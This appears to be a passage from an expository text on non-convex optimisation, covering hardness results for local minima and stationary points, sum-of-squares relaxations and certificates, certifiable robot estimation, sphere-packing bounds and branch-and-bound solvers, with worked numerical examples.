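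Even if some points are hard to check, a method might be able to avoid them and find another local optimum that is easy to verify. Panos Pardalos and Stephen Vavasis put this question on a list of open problems in 1992. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) ruled out the possibility for quadratic functions over a polytope, assuming P ≠ NP, in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function*. They showed that, under this assumption, no polynomial-time method can always find a point within distance cⁿ of a local optimum, where n is the number of variables and c is any constant.

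The proof starts from the question of whether a network of n people contains r mutual strangers. With k = r − ½, the problem is to minimise xᵀ(k(I + A) − J)x over x ≥ 0, subject to the entries of x summing to at most B, where B is 3cⁿ√n rounded up.

If the largest group of strangers has fewer than k members, the objective is positive everywhere except at the origin. Moving any other point towards the origin lowers the objective, so the origin is the only local optimum.

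If the largest group has more than k members, some points have negative values, and no point with a sum below B is a local optimum. Scaling such a point down lowers a positive value, and scaling it up lowers a negative one, so only points with value 0 remain. The origin is not a local optimum because points arbitrarily close to it have negative values. Any other point with value 0 could be a local optimum only if the largest group among the people with non-zero entries had exactly k members, which is impossible because k is not a whole number. Every local optimum therefore lies on the face where the sum is B, at least 3cⁿ from the origin.

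No point is within cⁿ of both the origin and that face, so we could tell which case holds from any answer with the promised accuracy. For Ann, Bob and Carol with c = 1, B is 6. The only local optimum is the origin when r = 3, and every local optimum lies on the face x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 6, which is 3.46 from the origin, when r = 2.

The feasible set grows along with the error of cⁿ, so that error is less generous than it sounds. In a version where the problem contains only whole numbers of size at most 2n, the two possible locations of a local optimum are 2√n apart, and getting within 0.99√n of a local optimum is already too hard. A fairer description of the result is that a method cannot be sure of ending up in the right half.

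For polynomials without constraints, the difficulty varies more oddly. In *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions* (2020), Ahmadi and Zhang work out how the difficulty of questions about local minima depends on the polynomial's degree.

| | Check a given point, degree 3 | Decide whether one exists, degree 3 | Check a given point, degree 4 | Decide whether one exists, degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
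| Stationary point | easy | NP-hard | easy | NP-hard |
| Local optimum | easy | semidefinite programs | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Local minima of cubic polynomials are easier to find than stationary points, although every local minimum is a stationary point. A non-constant cubic in one variable has at most one local minimum, so a cubic polynomial must be constant along the line joining any two of its local minima. Its local minima therefore form a convex set. The other stationary points have no such structure and can encode a hard problem.

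### Finding a point with a small gradient

The encoding is short. Any list of equations q₁(x) = 0, …, qₘ(x) = 0 becomes one function if each equation gets a multiplier of its own:

p(x, y) = y₁q₁(x) + … + yₘqₘ(x).

The slope of p in the direction yᵢ is qᵢ(x), so every equation qᵢ(x) = 0 holds at a stationary point. Conversely, any solution x together with y = 0 is a stationary point. If the equations are quadratic, p is a cubic.

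The stones from the last section give a small example. For weights 1, 1 and 4, the equations are x₁² = 1, x₂² = 1, x₃² = 1 and x₁ + x₂ + 4x₃ = 0. The sum of the squared errors in these equations is the partition polynomial, which is never less than about 0.509. The squared length of the gradient of p is at least this sum, so the gradient is longer than 0.71 everywhere and p has no stationary point. For weights 1, 2 and 3, p has a stationary point at x = (1, 1, −1) and y = 0. Multiplying p by 1,000 would widen the gap between the two cases, because the gradient would be longer than 710 everywhere for the first set of weights and still zero at the stationary point for the second.

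Ahmadi and Hall (2026), in *On Approximate Computation of Critical Points*, prove by this kind of argument that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find a point with gradient length at most 2ⁿ for every cubic polynomial in n variables that has a stationary point. This holds even for polynomials that have a stationary point whose coordinates are all −1, 0 or 1. The bound can be as large as 2ⁿ because multiplying a polynomial by a huge constant multiplies its gradient by the same constant.

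Ahmadi and Hall's main theorem removes that effect by measuring the gradient against the largest coefficient, C. At the origin, the gradient of a polynomial is the list of its linear coefficients, so its length is at most C√n, and reaching that accuracy takes no computation. The theorem shows that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound with even a slightly smaller power of n, such as C·n^0.49, unless P = NP. The proof uses equations that describe a fully linked group in a network, and gives each equation K multipliers instead of one. Every violated equation then appears K times in the gradient, so the gradient is at least √K long when no such group exists, while the coefficients don't change. Almost all the variables are multipliers, and with enough copies √K is nearly as large as √n.

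The difficulty depends on having many variables. *Computing Equilibrium Points of Electrostatic Potentials (2025)* studies how to find the points where the forces from a set of charges cancel. It gives an efficient method for a family of functions that includes cubics, as long as the number of variables is fixed.

### Why this does not contradict gradient descent

The cubic polynomials violate both assumptions of the gradient descent theorem. If some qᵢ(x) is nonzero, moving yᵢ in the right direction lowers p without limit, so f* is −∞ and the bound 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/T is infinite. The curvature also grows without limit as the variables grow, so no L is valid everywhere. On the example with weights 1, 1 and 4, gradient descent keeps lowering p forever.

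The quadratic programs are different, because a quadratic has constant curvature and is bounded on a polytope. The only difficulty is that a stationary point may not be a local optimum. The origin is always stationary in these programs, so a method can return it immediately.

Requiring f to be bounded below does not by itself remove the hardness. A differentiable function that is bounded below always has points with arbitrarily small gradients, but finding one in a given region can be hard. Ahmadi and Hall construct polynomials of degree six that are bounded below and have a stationary point whose coordinates are all −1, 0 or 1 if a network contains a fully linked group of a given size. If it doesn't, the polynomial slopes downhill along a set of extra variables, and the terms that eventually turn it upward take effect only exponentially far out, so every point with a small gradient lies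 outside a ball of radius 2ⁿ. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a point with a small gradient inside the ball when the nearby stationary point exists, even at the loose accuracy the cubic theorem allows. This is consistent with the gradient descent theorem, because f(x₀) − f* is exponentially large.

Multiplying the partition polynomial F(x) by e^w, where w is a new variable, gives a simpler example. The slope along w is e^w·F(x), which is zero only if F(x) = 0, so the stationary points are exactly the equal divisions of the stones, and all of them are global optima. Gradient descent can shrink the gradient by decreasing w, without finding an equal division. The weights 1, 1 and 4 have no equal division, so no stationary point exists, but at w = −20 the gradient can be as short as 10⁻⁹.

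Functions of this form are invex, meaning that every stationary point is a global optimum, and the example shows why this alone doesn't make a function easy to minimise. Ahmadi and Hall strengthen this result using equations that are guaranteed to have a solution. A fast method for finding exact stationary points of the resulting functions would find Nash equilibria of two-player games in polynomial time. It would also refute the *Planted Clique conjecture*, which holds that no fast method can find a moderately large group of nodes, all linked to each other, hidden in a random network. Measuring the error as the distance to a stationary point, instead of the length of the gradient, doesn't make the problem easier.

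### When accuracy is counted in digits

Suppose every assumption holds, and L and f(x₀) − f* both equal 1. Gradient descent then needs about 1/ε² steps, so each further decimal digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many steps. A polynomial-time method, in the strict sense, would need only modestly more work for each further digit, as interior-point methods do for linear programs.

*The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (Hollender and Zampetakis, 2023) proves that finding a point where the gradient is nearly zero is complete for the class PLS (polynomial local search), even with two variables, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. A problem in PLS comes with two fast programs, one that scores each candidate and one that proposes a neighbour for it, and the task is to find a candidate whose neighbour is no better. A solution always exists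 because the scores can't improve forever, but the path to it may be exponentially long. Gradient descent is a search of this kind, with f as the score and the next step as the neighbour.

"Complete" means that the converse also holds, so a fast method for finding stationary points would give a fast method for every problem in PLS. The proof turns any PLS search into a function on the plane. A groove in the function follows the search from candidate to candidate, and a local optimum can form only where the groove ends, which is at a solution. A matching ridge controls the local maxima, and the pattern repeats across the plane to keep the function bounded.

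This is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. A problem that always has a solution can't be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, and a fast method for all of PLS is not known to imply P = NP. For methods that only evaluate f and its gradient, however, some limits have been proven without relying on any conjecture. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Number of variables | Evaluations needed | For ε = 10⁻⁶ |
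|---|---|---|
| 1 | log(1/ε) | 20 |
| 2 | 1/ε | a million |
| more than 1/ε² | 1/ε² | a trillion |

With very many variables, no method of this kind beats gradient descent by more than a constant factor under these assumptions. With two variables, Hollender and Zampetakis do better by shrinking a box that contains an approximately stationary point, one where the gradient has length at most ε. Suppose f is never negative, and draw a square around x₀ that extends 2f(x₀)/ε in each direction. If the gradient were longer than ε throughout the square, a path of steepest descent would lose more than ε in height per unit of distance, and f would be negative by the time the path reached the edge. So the square contains an approximately stationary point. The method evaluates f along two lines that cut the square into thirds, uses the values to decide which outer third it can discard, and repeats until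 the remaining rectangle is tiny. It saves work by searching along lines instead of over the whole area. Hollender and Zampetakis leave open exactly how much work is needed for any fixed number of variables above two.

An ε-second-order stationary point must also have almost no negative curvature. Kontogiannis and colleagues prove that finding one without constraints is also PLS-complete. With constraints, finding an approximate stationary point in a box is in a class inside PLS that theorists believe is smaller, partly because a point on the boundary can qualify even though its gradient is not small. But finding an approximate second-order stationary point in a polytope is NP-hard.

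## When does a convex relaxation certify a non-convex optimum?

The hardness results of the last two sections rule out a method that certifies every non-convex problem. They do not rule out certificates for particular problems, and the most productive way to find them is to solve an easier convex problem. A *relaxation* of a problem either enlarges the feasible set, lowers the objective, or does both. Every feasible point of the original is still available at the same cost or less, so the relaxation's optimal value is a lower bound on f*. If the relaxation is convex, a solver can compute that bound and prove it with the weights of the dual problem. For any feasible point x̂,

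relaxed optimal value ≤ f* ≤ f(x̂).

If the two ends are equal, x̂ is a global optimum. Researchers call a relaxation *tight* when its optimal value equals f*.

A tight convex relaxation always exists in principle. It replaces the single point with a probability distribution over the feasible points and minimises the average of f. No average can be lower than f*, and a distribution that puts all its weight on a global optimum reaches f*. The average is linear in the distribution, and a mixture of two distributions is a distribution, so the new problem is convex. But a distribution may take infinitely many numbers to describe, so practical relaxations keep only a few of them.

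### The two-valley function again

The objective (x² − 1)² + 0.3x expands to x⁴ − 2x² + 0.3x + 1. Let m₁, m₂, m₃ and m₄ be the averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴. The relaxed objective is the average m₄ − 2m₂ + 0.3m₁ + 1, which is linear in these variables. Without further conditions, the solver could return impossible values, such as a negative m₂. The average of (p + qx + rx²)² can never be negative, whatever p, q and r are. This condition holds exactly when the 3 × 3 matrix with rows (1, m₁, m₂), (m₁, m₂, m₃) and (m₂, m₃, m₄) is positive semidefinite, so imposing it makes the relaxation a small semidefinite program.

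Its solution is m₁ = −1.036, m₂ = 1.072, m₃ = −1.111 and m₄ = 1.150, with value −0.305. Up to rounding, these are the first four powers of −1.036, so the global minimum is −0.305, attained at −1.036.

The dual problem supplies the proof. It looks for the largest λ for which f(x) − λ is a sum of squares. Parrilo and Sturmfels, in *Minimizing Polynomial Functions*, show that this too is a question about one matrix. Write f(x) − λ as zᵀQz, where z = (1, x, x²). The rows of Q must be

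(1 − λ, 0.15, −c), (0.15, 2c − 2, 0) and (−c, 0, 1).

The number c is free because x² arises both as x times x and as 1 times x². If Q is positive semidefinite, factoring it turns zᵀQz into a sum of squares, and every sum of squares arises this way. For a given c above 1, the largest λ that keeps Q positive semidefinite is

λ = 1 − c² − 0.0225/(2c − 2).

With c = 1.1 this is −0.3225, the bound from the first section. With c = 1.05 it is −0.3275. The best choice is c = 1.072, which gives

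f(x) = (x² − 1.072)² + 0.145(x + 1.036)² − 0.305,

up to rounding. Both squares vanish at x = −1.036, so −0.305 is the optimal value.

A strict proof has to account for rounding. Setting c = 1.0725 exactly makes the second square 0.145(x + 30/29)², and expanding the squares by hand then proves that f(x) ≥ −0.305429 for every x. This bound is less than a millionth below the true minimum.

### Several variables and constraints

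For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, z lists every product of the variables up to degree d, so the matrix has (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows. Parrilo and Sturmfels compare the relaxation with algebraic methods that find every stationary point, including those with complex coordinates. A general polynomial of degree four in 13 variables has 1,594,323 such points, while the matrix has 105 rows. In their experiments, with up to 15 variables, the bound almost always equalled the optimal value.

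It does not always do so. In one variable, and for quadratics in any number of variables, every non-negative polynomial is a sum of squares, but Hilbert showed in 1888 that this fails in general. A standard example is due to Motzkin:

M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y².

The minimum of M is −1, at the four points where x and y are each 1 or −1. Yet M − λ is not a sum of squares for any λ, so the sum-of-squares bound is −∞. The terms inside the squares could have degree at most three. They cannot include x³, because its square would leave an x⁶ that nothing cancels. Once x³ is excluded, the same argument excludes x² and then x, and likewise the powers of y. Only 1, xy, x²y and xy² remain, and among these only xy times itself gives x²y². The coefficient of x²y² would then be zero or more, but in M it is −3.

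Constraints offer a way out, and they also repair the Lagrangian. For the two-valley function over x ≥ 0, fixed weights left a duality gap of 0.294. A weight that varies with x does better. Up to rounding,

f(x) − 0.294 = (x − 0.960)²(x² + 0.766) + 1.920(x − 0.960)² · x.

The first term is never negative, and the second is a non-negative weight times x, so it is also non-negative when x ≥ 0. This proves that 0.294 is optimal. The weight, 1.920(x − 0.960)², is zero at the optimum, where the constraint is not tight, and large at the lower minimum that the constraint excludes. Lasserre (2018) points out in *The Moment-SOS hierarchy* that a non-zero weight of this kind shows that the constraint matters even when it is not tight at the optimum, since removing it would lower the optimal value. Here the value would fall to −0.305.

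In general, with constraints written as gⱼ(x) ≥ 0, the aim is an identity

f(x) − λ = s₀(x) + s₁(x)g₁(x) + … + sₘ(x)gₘ(x),

in which every s is a sum of squares. Any such identity proves that λ is a lower bound. If no term on the right may have degree above 2d, finding the best λ is a semidefinite program. Raising d allows more identities, so the bound can only improve. Jean Lasserre and Pablo Parrilo developed this sequence of programs around 2000, and it is known as the sum-of-squares or Lasserre hierarchy.

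The hierarchy's convergence follows from a theorem of Mihai Putinar. If the constraints include an explicit limit on the size of x, such as R² − ‖x‖² ≥ 0, the theorem guarantees an identity of this form, of some degree, for every polynomial that is strictly positive on the feasible set. For any λ below f*, f − λ is such a polynomial, so some step of the hierarchy gives a lower bound of at least λ. The bounds therefore rise to f*.

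At λ = f* the polynomial touches zero and the theorem no longer applies, so the hierarchy might approach f* without ever reaching it. It usually does reach it. Jiawang Nie proved that it reaches f* after finitely many steps if every global optimum satisfies three standard conditions: the gradients of the tight constraints are linearly independent, their KKT weights are all positive, and the Lagrangian curves upward in the remaining directions. Only exceptional choices of coefficients violate these conditions. *Optimality Conditions and Finite Convergence of Lasserre's Hierarchy* (2012) gives an example where the hierarchy never reaches f*, a three-variable version of Motzkin's polynomial over the unit ball. A solver can often detect that the hierarchy has reached f*. If the rank of the matrix of averages stops growing in a suitable way from one degree to the next, the averages come from as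 many actual points as the rank. These points are all global optima, and linear algebra recovers them.

What the user does not know is how many steps this will take. According to Cartis and Zhu (2026), in *Sufficiently Regularized Nonnegative Quartic Polynomials are Sum-of-Squares*, the number can be arbitrarily large. The guaranteed rate is very poor. In *Convergence rate for linear minimizer-estimators in the moment-sum-of-squares hierarchy* (2025), the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to d^(−1/(2.5nL)), where L is a constant that depends on the problem. With ten variables and L = 1, halving that bound means multiplying d by 2²⁵, about 34 million. Practice is much kinder than this, but each step is expensive:

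| Variables | Rows at d = 1 | Rows at d = 2 | Rows at d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 286 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | 176,851 |

Lasserre considers the plain method practical only for small and medium problems. If each constraint and each piece of the objective involves only a few variables, a version that exploits this can handle thousands of variables. Engineers have used that version to plan the flow of power through electricity networks.

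No fixed step can be tight for every problem unless P = NP, because such a step would solve the partition problem in polynomial time. But some problems have structure that guarantees tightness. For example, some optimisation methods repeatedly minimise a cubic approximation of the objective plus a penalty proportional to ‖s‖⁴, where s is the proposed change in the variables. Cartis and Zhu prove, under mild assumptions, that when the penalty's weight is large enough, this model minus its minimum is a sum of squares, so a single semidefinite program finds the minimum exactly. The sum-of-squares property can fail if the penalty uses the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of s instead of ‖s‖⁴, even with an arbitrarily large weight.

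### The smallest eigenvalue

Two important non-convex problems are tight at the first step for every choice of coefficients. One is to minimise xᵀAx over all x of length 1, where A is a symmetric matrix. The sphere is not a convex set, and the objective is also non-convex if A has a negative eigenvalue. But if A − λI is positive semidefinite, then xᵀAx ≥ λ‖x‖² = λ for every x of length 1. The largest such λ is the smallest eigenvalue of A, and a corresponding unit eigenvector attains the bound.

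The function 4x₁x₂ + 3x₂² equals (x₁ + 2x₂)² − (x₁² + x₂²), so it is at least −1 on the unit circle. It reaches −1 where x₁ = −2x₂, for instance at (2, −1)/√5. This minimum is the smaller eigenvalue of the function's symmetric matrix, and the larger one is 4.

Local search works on this problem too, because every point that passes the first- and second-order tests is a global optimum. *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes* (2022) explains why. Let wᵢ be the square of x's coordinate along the i-th of the perpendicular eigenvectors. The wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, and the objective is the sum of each eigenvalue times its wᵢ, so the problem is a linear program in w. The argument needs the eigenvectors only to exist, not to be known in advance.

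### A quadratic over a ball

The other problem is to minimise xᵀAx + 2a·x subject to ‖x‖² ≤ δ, again for any symmetric A. It arises in *trust-region methods*, which replace a complicated objective with a quadratic model and minimise it within a ball where the model is expected to be accurate. Quadratic programming over a polytope is NP-hard even with a single concave direction, but over a ball it remains tractable with any number of them.

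A feasible x is a global optimum exactly when some weight λ ≥ 0 satisfies three conditions, which Salahi, Taati and Wolkowicz (2015), in *Local Nonglobal Minima for Solving Large Scale Extended Trust Region Subproblems*, set out:

- (A + λI)x = −a
- λ(‖x‖² − δ) = 0
- A + λI is positive semidefinite

The first two are the KKT conditions, which spurious local optima also satisfy. The third makes the Lagrangian convex, and in any problem with a convex Lagrangian, the KKT conditions prove global optimality. The ball is special because the converse also holds, so every global optimum has such a weight. According to *On local minimizers of generalized trust-region subproblem* (2021), Gay, Sorensen, and Moré and Sorensen established this in the early 1980s, and a proof that the problem is solvable in polynomial time followed about ten years later.

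A one-variable example is minimising −x² + x subject to x² ≤ 1, where the ball is an interval and A = −1. The global optimum is x = −1, with value −2, and x = 1 is a spurious local optimum with value 0. At x = −1 the first condition gives λ = 1.5, so A + λ = 0.5, which is positive. At x = 1 it gives λ = 0.5, so A + λ = −0.5, which is negative, and x = 1 fails the test.

The result depends on the optimal value being a convex function of the limit on x², even though the problem is not convex in x. If that limit is s instead of 1, the optimal value is −s − √s, which is convex in s. The section on duality used this kind of hidden convexity to prove that the best bound equals f*. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming*, give a complete proof that any two quadratic functions have this hidden convexity and study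 when further constraints preserve it.

Adding x ≤ 0 to the example preserves its hidden convexity, but adding x ≥ 0 destroys it. With x ≥ 0, the optimal value as a function of s is 0 up to s = 1 and √s − s after that, so its graph bends downwards at s = 1. The optimal value there is 0, but the best bound from fixed weights is −1.

The optimum is still easy to find and to prove. Salahi and colleagues use the fact that the ball problem has at most one local optimum that is not global. With one linear constraint added, the answer must be the ball problem's global optimum, its one spurious local optimum, or the best point on the boundary of the new constraint, which is a ball problem with one variable fewer. In the example these are −1, which is infeasible, and 1 and 0, which both have value 0. The next step of the hierarchy also closes the gap, with the identity

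x − x² = ½x²(1 − x)² + (1 − x)² · x + ½x² · (1 − x²).

Every term on the right is non-negative when x ≥ 0 and x² ≤ 1.

### Solving locally, then certifying

Robots estimate their own position and the shape of their surroundings by minimising non-convex error functions, usually with fast local methods. These may stop at a spurious local optimum and give a wrong estimate. Semidefinite solvers are normally too slow to run on board, so researchers use the relaxation only to check the local method's answer. Iguchi, Mixon and colleagues (2015), in *Probably certifiably correct k-means clustering*, credit Afonso Bandeira with this combination of fast solvers and certificates. They applied it to clustering and proved that the relaxation is tight with high probability if the data points are drawn at random from well-behaved clusters. *Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization* (2026) reports that such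 relaxations recover global optima in many practical robotics and vision problems, and that the user can verify each success afterwards.

The usual starting point is to write the problem as minimising xᵀCx subject to quadratic equations xᵀAᵢx = bᵢ. Any problem with polynomial objective and constraints can take this form, at the price of extra variables. The relaxation replaces the matrix of products xxᵀ by an arbitrary positive semidefinite matrix X. To certify a candidate x̂, it is enough to find weights λᵢ for which the matrix H = C + λ₁A₁ + … + λₘAₘ satisfies Hx̂ = 0 and is positive semidefinite. For every feasible x,

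xᵀCx = xᵀHx − (λ₁b₁ + … + λₘbₘ) ≥ −(λ₁b₁ + … + λₘbₘ) = x̂ᵀCx̂.

If Hx̂ = 0 determines the weights, modellers can find them quickly by solving linear equations. But they often have to add redundant constraints to make the relaxation tight. For example, they may require a rotation matrix to have perpendicular columns as well as perpendicular rows. The extra constraints don't change the original problem, but they shrink the relaxation's feasible set. They also leave infinitely many weights that solve Hx̂ = 0, only some of which make H positive semidefinite.

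For this case, *Following a Unique Path* (Holmes, Goudar and Barfoot, 2026) proposes CP-Cert, a method that uses the *central path*, the path that interior-point solvers follow through the feasible set. The weights are unique at each point of this path.

1. Start from X̂ = x̂x̂ᵀ and add a small multiple of the identity matrix, which moves it into the interior of the set of positive semidefinite matrices.
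2. Take Newton steps towards the central path, and follow the path back towards X̂.
3. After each step, compute the weights and build H. If H passes both tests to within a small tolerance, return it as the certificate.
4. Give up if the iterate turns too far away from X̂, or if the steps become negligible or run out.

The method returns to its starting point, but this produces the weights. It is fast because the iterates stay near a known point, so the method can compute one approximate solution of its large linear system at the start and reuse it throughout.

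Holmes and colleagues tested CP-Cert on matching points between two 3D scans of the same object, with 100 proposed matches, half of them wrong. In 842 of 900 trials, a full semidefinite solver confirmed the relaxation was tight, so they knew the true optimum. The table gives percentages for those trials. CLIPPER is a local solver for this objective, Mosek is the full semidefinite solver, and PMC and RANSAC are matching methods that optimise something slightly different.

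| Source of the candidate | Global, certified | Global, not certified | Not global, not certified | Not global, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 83.02 | 0.24 | 16.75 | 0 |
| Mosek | 99.29 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| PMC | 50.83 | 0 | 49.17 | 0 |
| RANSAC | 22.45 | 0 | 77.55 | 0 |

CP-Cert never certified a wrong answer, and it was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Mosek. With 200 proposed matches and nearly 20,000 constraints, it took about a tenth of a second. A second test was to find a camera's position from matched points three metres away. The local solver reached the global optimum from 72% of its starting points, and CP-Cert certified exactly those runs, in about a millisecond each.

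On recorded flights of a drone, it certified 93% to 94% of the matching problems and all of the position estimates. Successful matching certificates took 0.35 to 0.98 seconds on average, and failed attempts took 2 to 4.6 seconds. These times are still too slow for continuous use. The settings also need tuning for each class of problem.

A certificate proves only that a solution is optimal for the stated objective. The matching score depends on how much disagreement between distances the user tolerates. When Holmes and colleagues set this tolerance at 30 or more times its nominal value, the global optimum included every proposed match, even the half that were wrong. They also acknowledge that certifying the matches and then the position is weaker than certifying both together.

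Weak sensor data causes a different problem: a robot's measurements may fit many positions equally well, as in a featureless corridor. Song (2026), in *Towards Certifiable State Estimation under Observability Degeneracy*, proves that the relaxation's value can remain tight in such cases even though its solution no longer identifies a single position, so it can still certify a candidate. The acceptance threshold then has to adapt to how weak the measurements are, or the test will reject optimal candidates.

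### When the two values do not meet

Certification can fail because the candidate is a spurious local optimum, because the relaxation is loose, or because the certifier missed weights that exist. In the table, CP-Cert failed to certify 0.71% of the solutions that Mosek had shown to be optimal. Almost all the certification failures for CLIPPER came from local optima, but the table leaves out the 58 trials in which the relaxation did not produce a single clear solution.

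Motzkin's polynomial is the extreme case of a loose bound, with a bound of −∞. The best-known example, the Goemans-Williamson relaxation of dividing a network in two, has a guaranteed limit on how loose its bound can be. Even when a bound is loose, showing that a candidate is not optimal requires finding a better point or proving that one exists.

### Packing spheres

The same logic solved the sphere-packing problem in two particular dimensions. The problem is to arrange equal balls in n-dimensional space, without overlap, so that they fill the largest possible fraction of it. Because this is a maximisation, a certificate is an upper bound on the density.

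Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies found a way to produce such bounds in 2003. They look for a smooth, rapidly decaying function h with h(0) = 1 that is zero or negative at every distance of r or more from the origin. Its Fourier transform ĥ, which describes h as a mixture of waves, must never be negative and must equal 1 at the origin. Given such an h, every packing has density at most the volume of a ball of radius r/2.

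The proof is easiest when the centres form a regular grid with one centre per volume v. We can scale the packing so that the centres are at least r apart. The Poisson summation formula equates the sum of h over the grid to 1/v times the sum of ĥ over a related grid. The sum of h is at most 1, because every term except h(0) = 1 is zero or negative. The other side is at least ĥ(0)/v = 1/v, because no term is negative. Hence v ≥ 1, so there is at most one ball of radius r/2 per unit of volume. A similar argument covers packings with no regular grid. All the conditions on h are linear, so for a fixed r the search for h is a linear program with infinitely many unknowns.

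In 2016 Maryna Viazovska constructed a function with r = √2 in eight dimensions. It gives a bound of π⁴/384, about 0.2537, which is exactly the density of the E₈ lattice packing. Within days she, Cohn and three others had a function with r = 2 in 24 dimensions, where the bound of π¹²/12!, about 0.0019, equals the density of the Leech lattice packing. In both dimensions the function certifies that no packing is denser.

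In three dimensions the best known bound of this kind is about 0.78, while the usual market stacking of oranges has density 0.7405. Thomas Hales proved in 1998, with a very long computer calculation, that no stacking is denser, so the gap exists because the bound is not tight.

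## How do exhaustive solvers prove that nothing better exists?

A relaxation that is loose over the whole feasible set is often nearly tight over a small piece of it. *Branch and bound* uses this by splitting the feasible set into pieces, computing a lower bound for each, and discarding every piece whose bound is above the best value found so far. Hales's calculation for the stacking of oranges worked largely this way, as do most programs that solve non-convex problems and prove the answer is optimal.

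Suppose gradient descent on the two-valley function f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x has already found x = −1.036, with value −0.305. For x ≥ 0 neither term is negative, so f is at least 0 and no point there can be better. This rules out the spurious minimum at 0.960 without having to find it. Below −2 the function is above 8, so only the interval from −2 to 0 is left to search.

A crude lower bound for the function on an interval is the smallest value of the squared term plus the smallest value of 0.3x. Between −2 and 0, the squared term is smallest at x = −1, where it is 0, and 0.3x is smallest at x = −2, where it is −0.6. Their sum, −0.6, is lower than any value the function takes on this interval, because the two minima are at different points. On a shorter interval, those points are closer together and the bound is better.

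| Interval | Smallest (x² − 1)² | Smallest 0.3x | Lower bound | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | split at −1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | discard |
| −2 to −1 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | split at −1.5 |
| −2 to −1.5 | 1.563 | −0.6 | 0.963 | discard |
| −1.5 to −1 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.45 | split at −1.25 |
| −1.5 to −1.25 | 0.316 | −0.45 | −0.134 | discard |
| −1.25 to −1 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 | still open |

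The lowest bound among the open pieces is a lower bound for the whole problem. The first split doesn't raise it, but the next two do. The optimality gap falls from 0.295 to 0.145 and then to 0.070, and each further split would roughly halve the gap. But the function is so flat near its minimum that the crude bound soon fails to rule out the neighbouring pieces. At a gap of a millionth, there would be several hundred tiny intervals around −1.036.

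A better bound avoids this. The curvature, 12x² − 4, is at least 8 wherever x ≤ −1, so the function is strongly convex there and the gradient bound from the section on convex problems applies. The slope at −1.036 is about −0.0037, so no point with x ≤ −1 has a value more than a millionth lower. The whole proof then has three lines:

- If x ≥ 0, then f(x) ≥ 0.
- If −1 ≤ x ≤ 0, then f(x) ≥ −0.3.
- If x ≤ −1, then f(x) ≥ −0.305429.

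Every number falls under one of them, so f* is at least −0.305429, the same bound that the sum of squares gave.

For a general problem, the method is:

1. Run a local method to get a good feasible point.
2. Compute a lower bound for each piece, usually from a convex relaxation.
3. Discard the pieces that contain no feasible point, and those whose bound is no lower than the best value found.
4. Split the open piece with the lowest bound, because the overall bound can't rise until that one does. Go back to step 2, and stop when the gap is small enough.

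The splits form a tree, with the whole feasible set at the root and the discarded pieces at the leaves. The finished tree is the certificate, and checking it means confirming that the leaves cover the feasible set and that each leaf's bound is correct. A badly chosen split makes the tree bigger but doesn't invalidate the proof.

### Bounds for products

With many variables, a solver usually breaks the formula into elementary operations, gives each result a variable of its own, and encloses each operation between convex bounds. Products are the most common case. Suppose w stands for xy, and x and y both lie between 0 and 1. Then (1 − x)(1 − y) can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives xy ≥ x + y − 1. Three similar products give the rest of the *McCormick inequalities*:

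w ≥ 0, w ≥ x + y − 1, w ≤ x, w ≤ y.

The first two inequalities together give the *convex envelope* of xy on this square, which is the highest convex function that never exceeds xy there. At the centre of the square the true product is ¼, while the inequalities allow any w from 0 to ½. On any rectangle, the largest error is a quarter of the product of the two side lengths, so halving both ranges divides the largest error by four.

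Suppose we minimise −xy subject to x + y = 1, with both variables between 0 and 1. The optimal value is −¼, at x = y = ½, but the relaxation, which replaces xy with w, allows w = ½ there and gives a bound of −½. Splitting the problem at x = ½ tightens this bound. If x ≤ ½, the constraint forces y ≥ ½, so (½ − x)(y − ½) ≥ 0. Expanding this gives xy ≤ ½(x + y) − ¼ = ¼, which raises the bound to −¼. The other half is symmetrical, so one split is enough to prove that −¼ is optimal.

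*Global Nonconvex Optimization with Integer Variables* (Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea. Its method, RPT-BB, multiplies every pair of constraints, which yields the McCormick inequalities and many others. A second version also requires the matrix of products to satisfy a positive semidefinite condition, as in the last section. If a whole-number variable comes out at 5.4, the method splits the problem into two cases, at most 5 and at least 6. Once all those variables have whole values, it cuts the feasible set across the direction in which the matrix of products differs most from the actual products.

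They compared both versions with BARON and SCIP, two established global solvers, on ten quadratic problems, most of them non-convex. Each problem came in four forms, depending on which variables were restricted to whole numbers or to 0 and 1, and each solver had an hour per case. The problems are all maximisations, so higher values are better. The last two columns show the all-integer forms of the two hardest problems.

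| Solver | Cases unproved after an hour, of 40 | 30 variables | 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPT-BB | 4 | 24,170, unproved | no feasible point found |
| RPT-BB with the matrix condition | 3 | 46,558, proved in 153 seconds | 44,574, unproved |
| BARON | 7 | 46,558, unproved | 51,542, unproved |
| SCIP | 3 | 41,217, unproved | −1,589, unproved |

On the 30-variable problem, BARON found the best answer but could not prove it was optimal. On the 40-variable problem, nobody knows the optimal value, and the solvers' answers differ so much that SCIP's alone would have badly misled a user. The number of variables is a poor predictor of difficulty, since SCIP proved the all-integer optimum of a 100-variable problem in 299 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair to BARON, because the version tested was from 2021. Bertsimas and colleagues still rate SCIP the best overall, though their own method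 did better on some of the harder cases.

### Why the tree can be enormous

In 1974 Robert Jeroslow described a very simple problem that defeats branching on single variables. Ask for 101 variables, each 0 or 1, with

2x₁ + 2x₂ + … + 2x₁₀₁ = 101.

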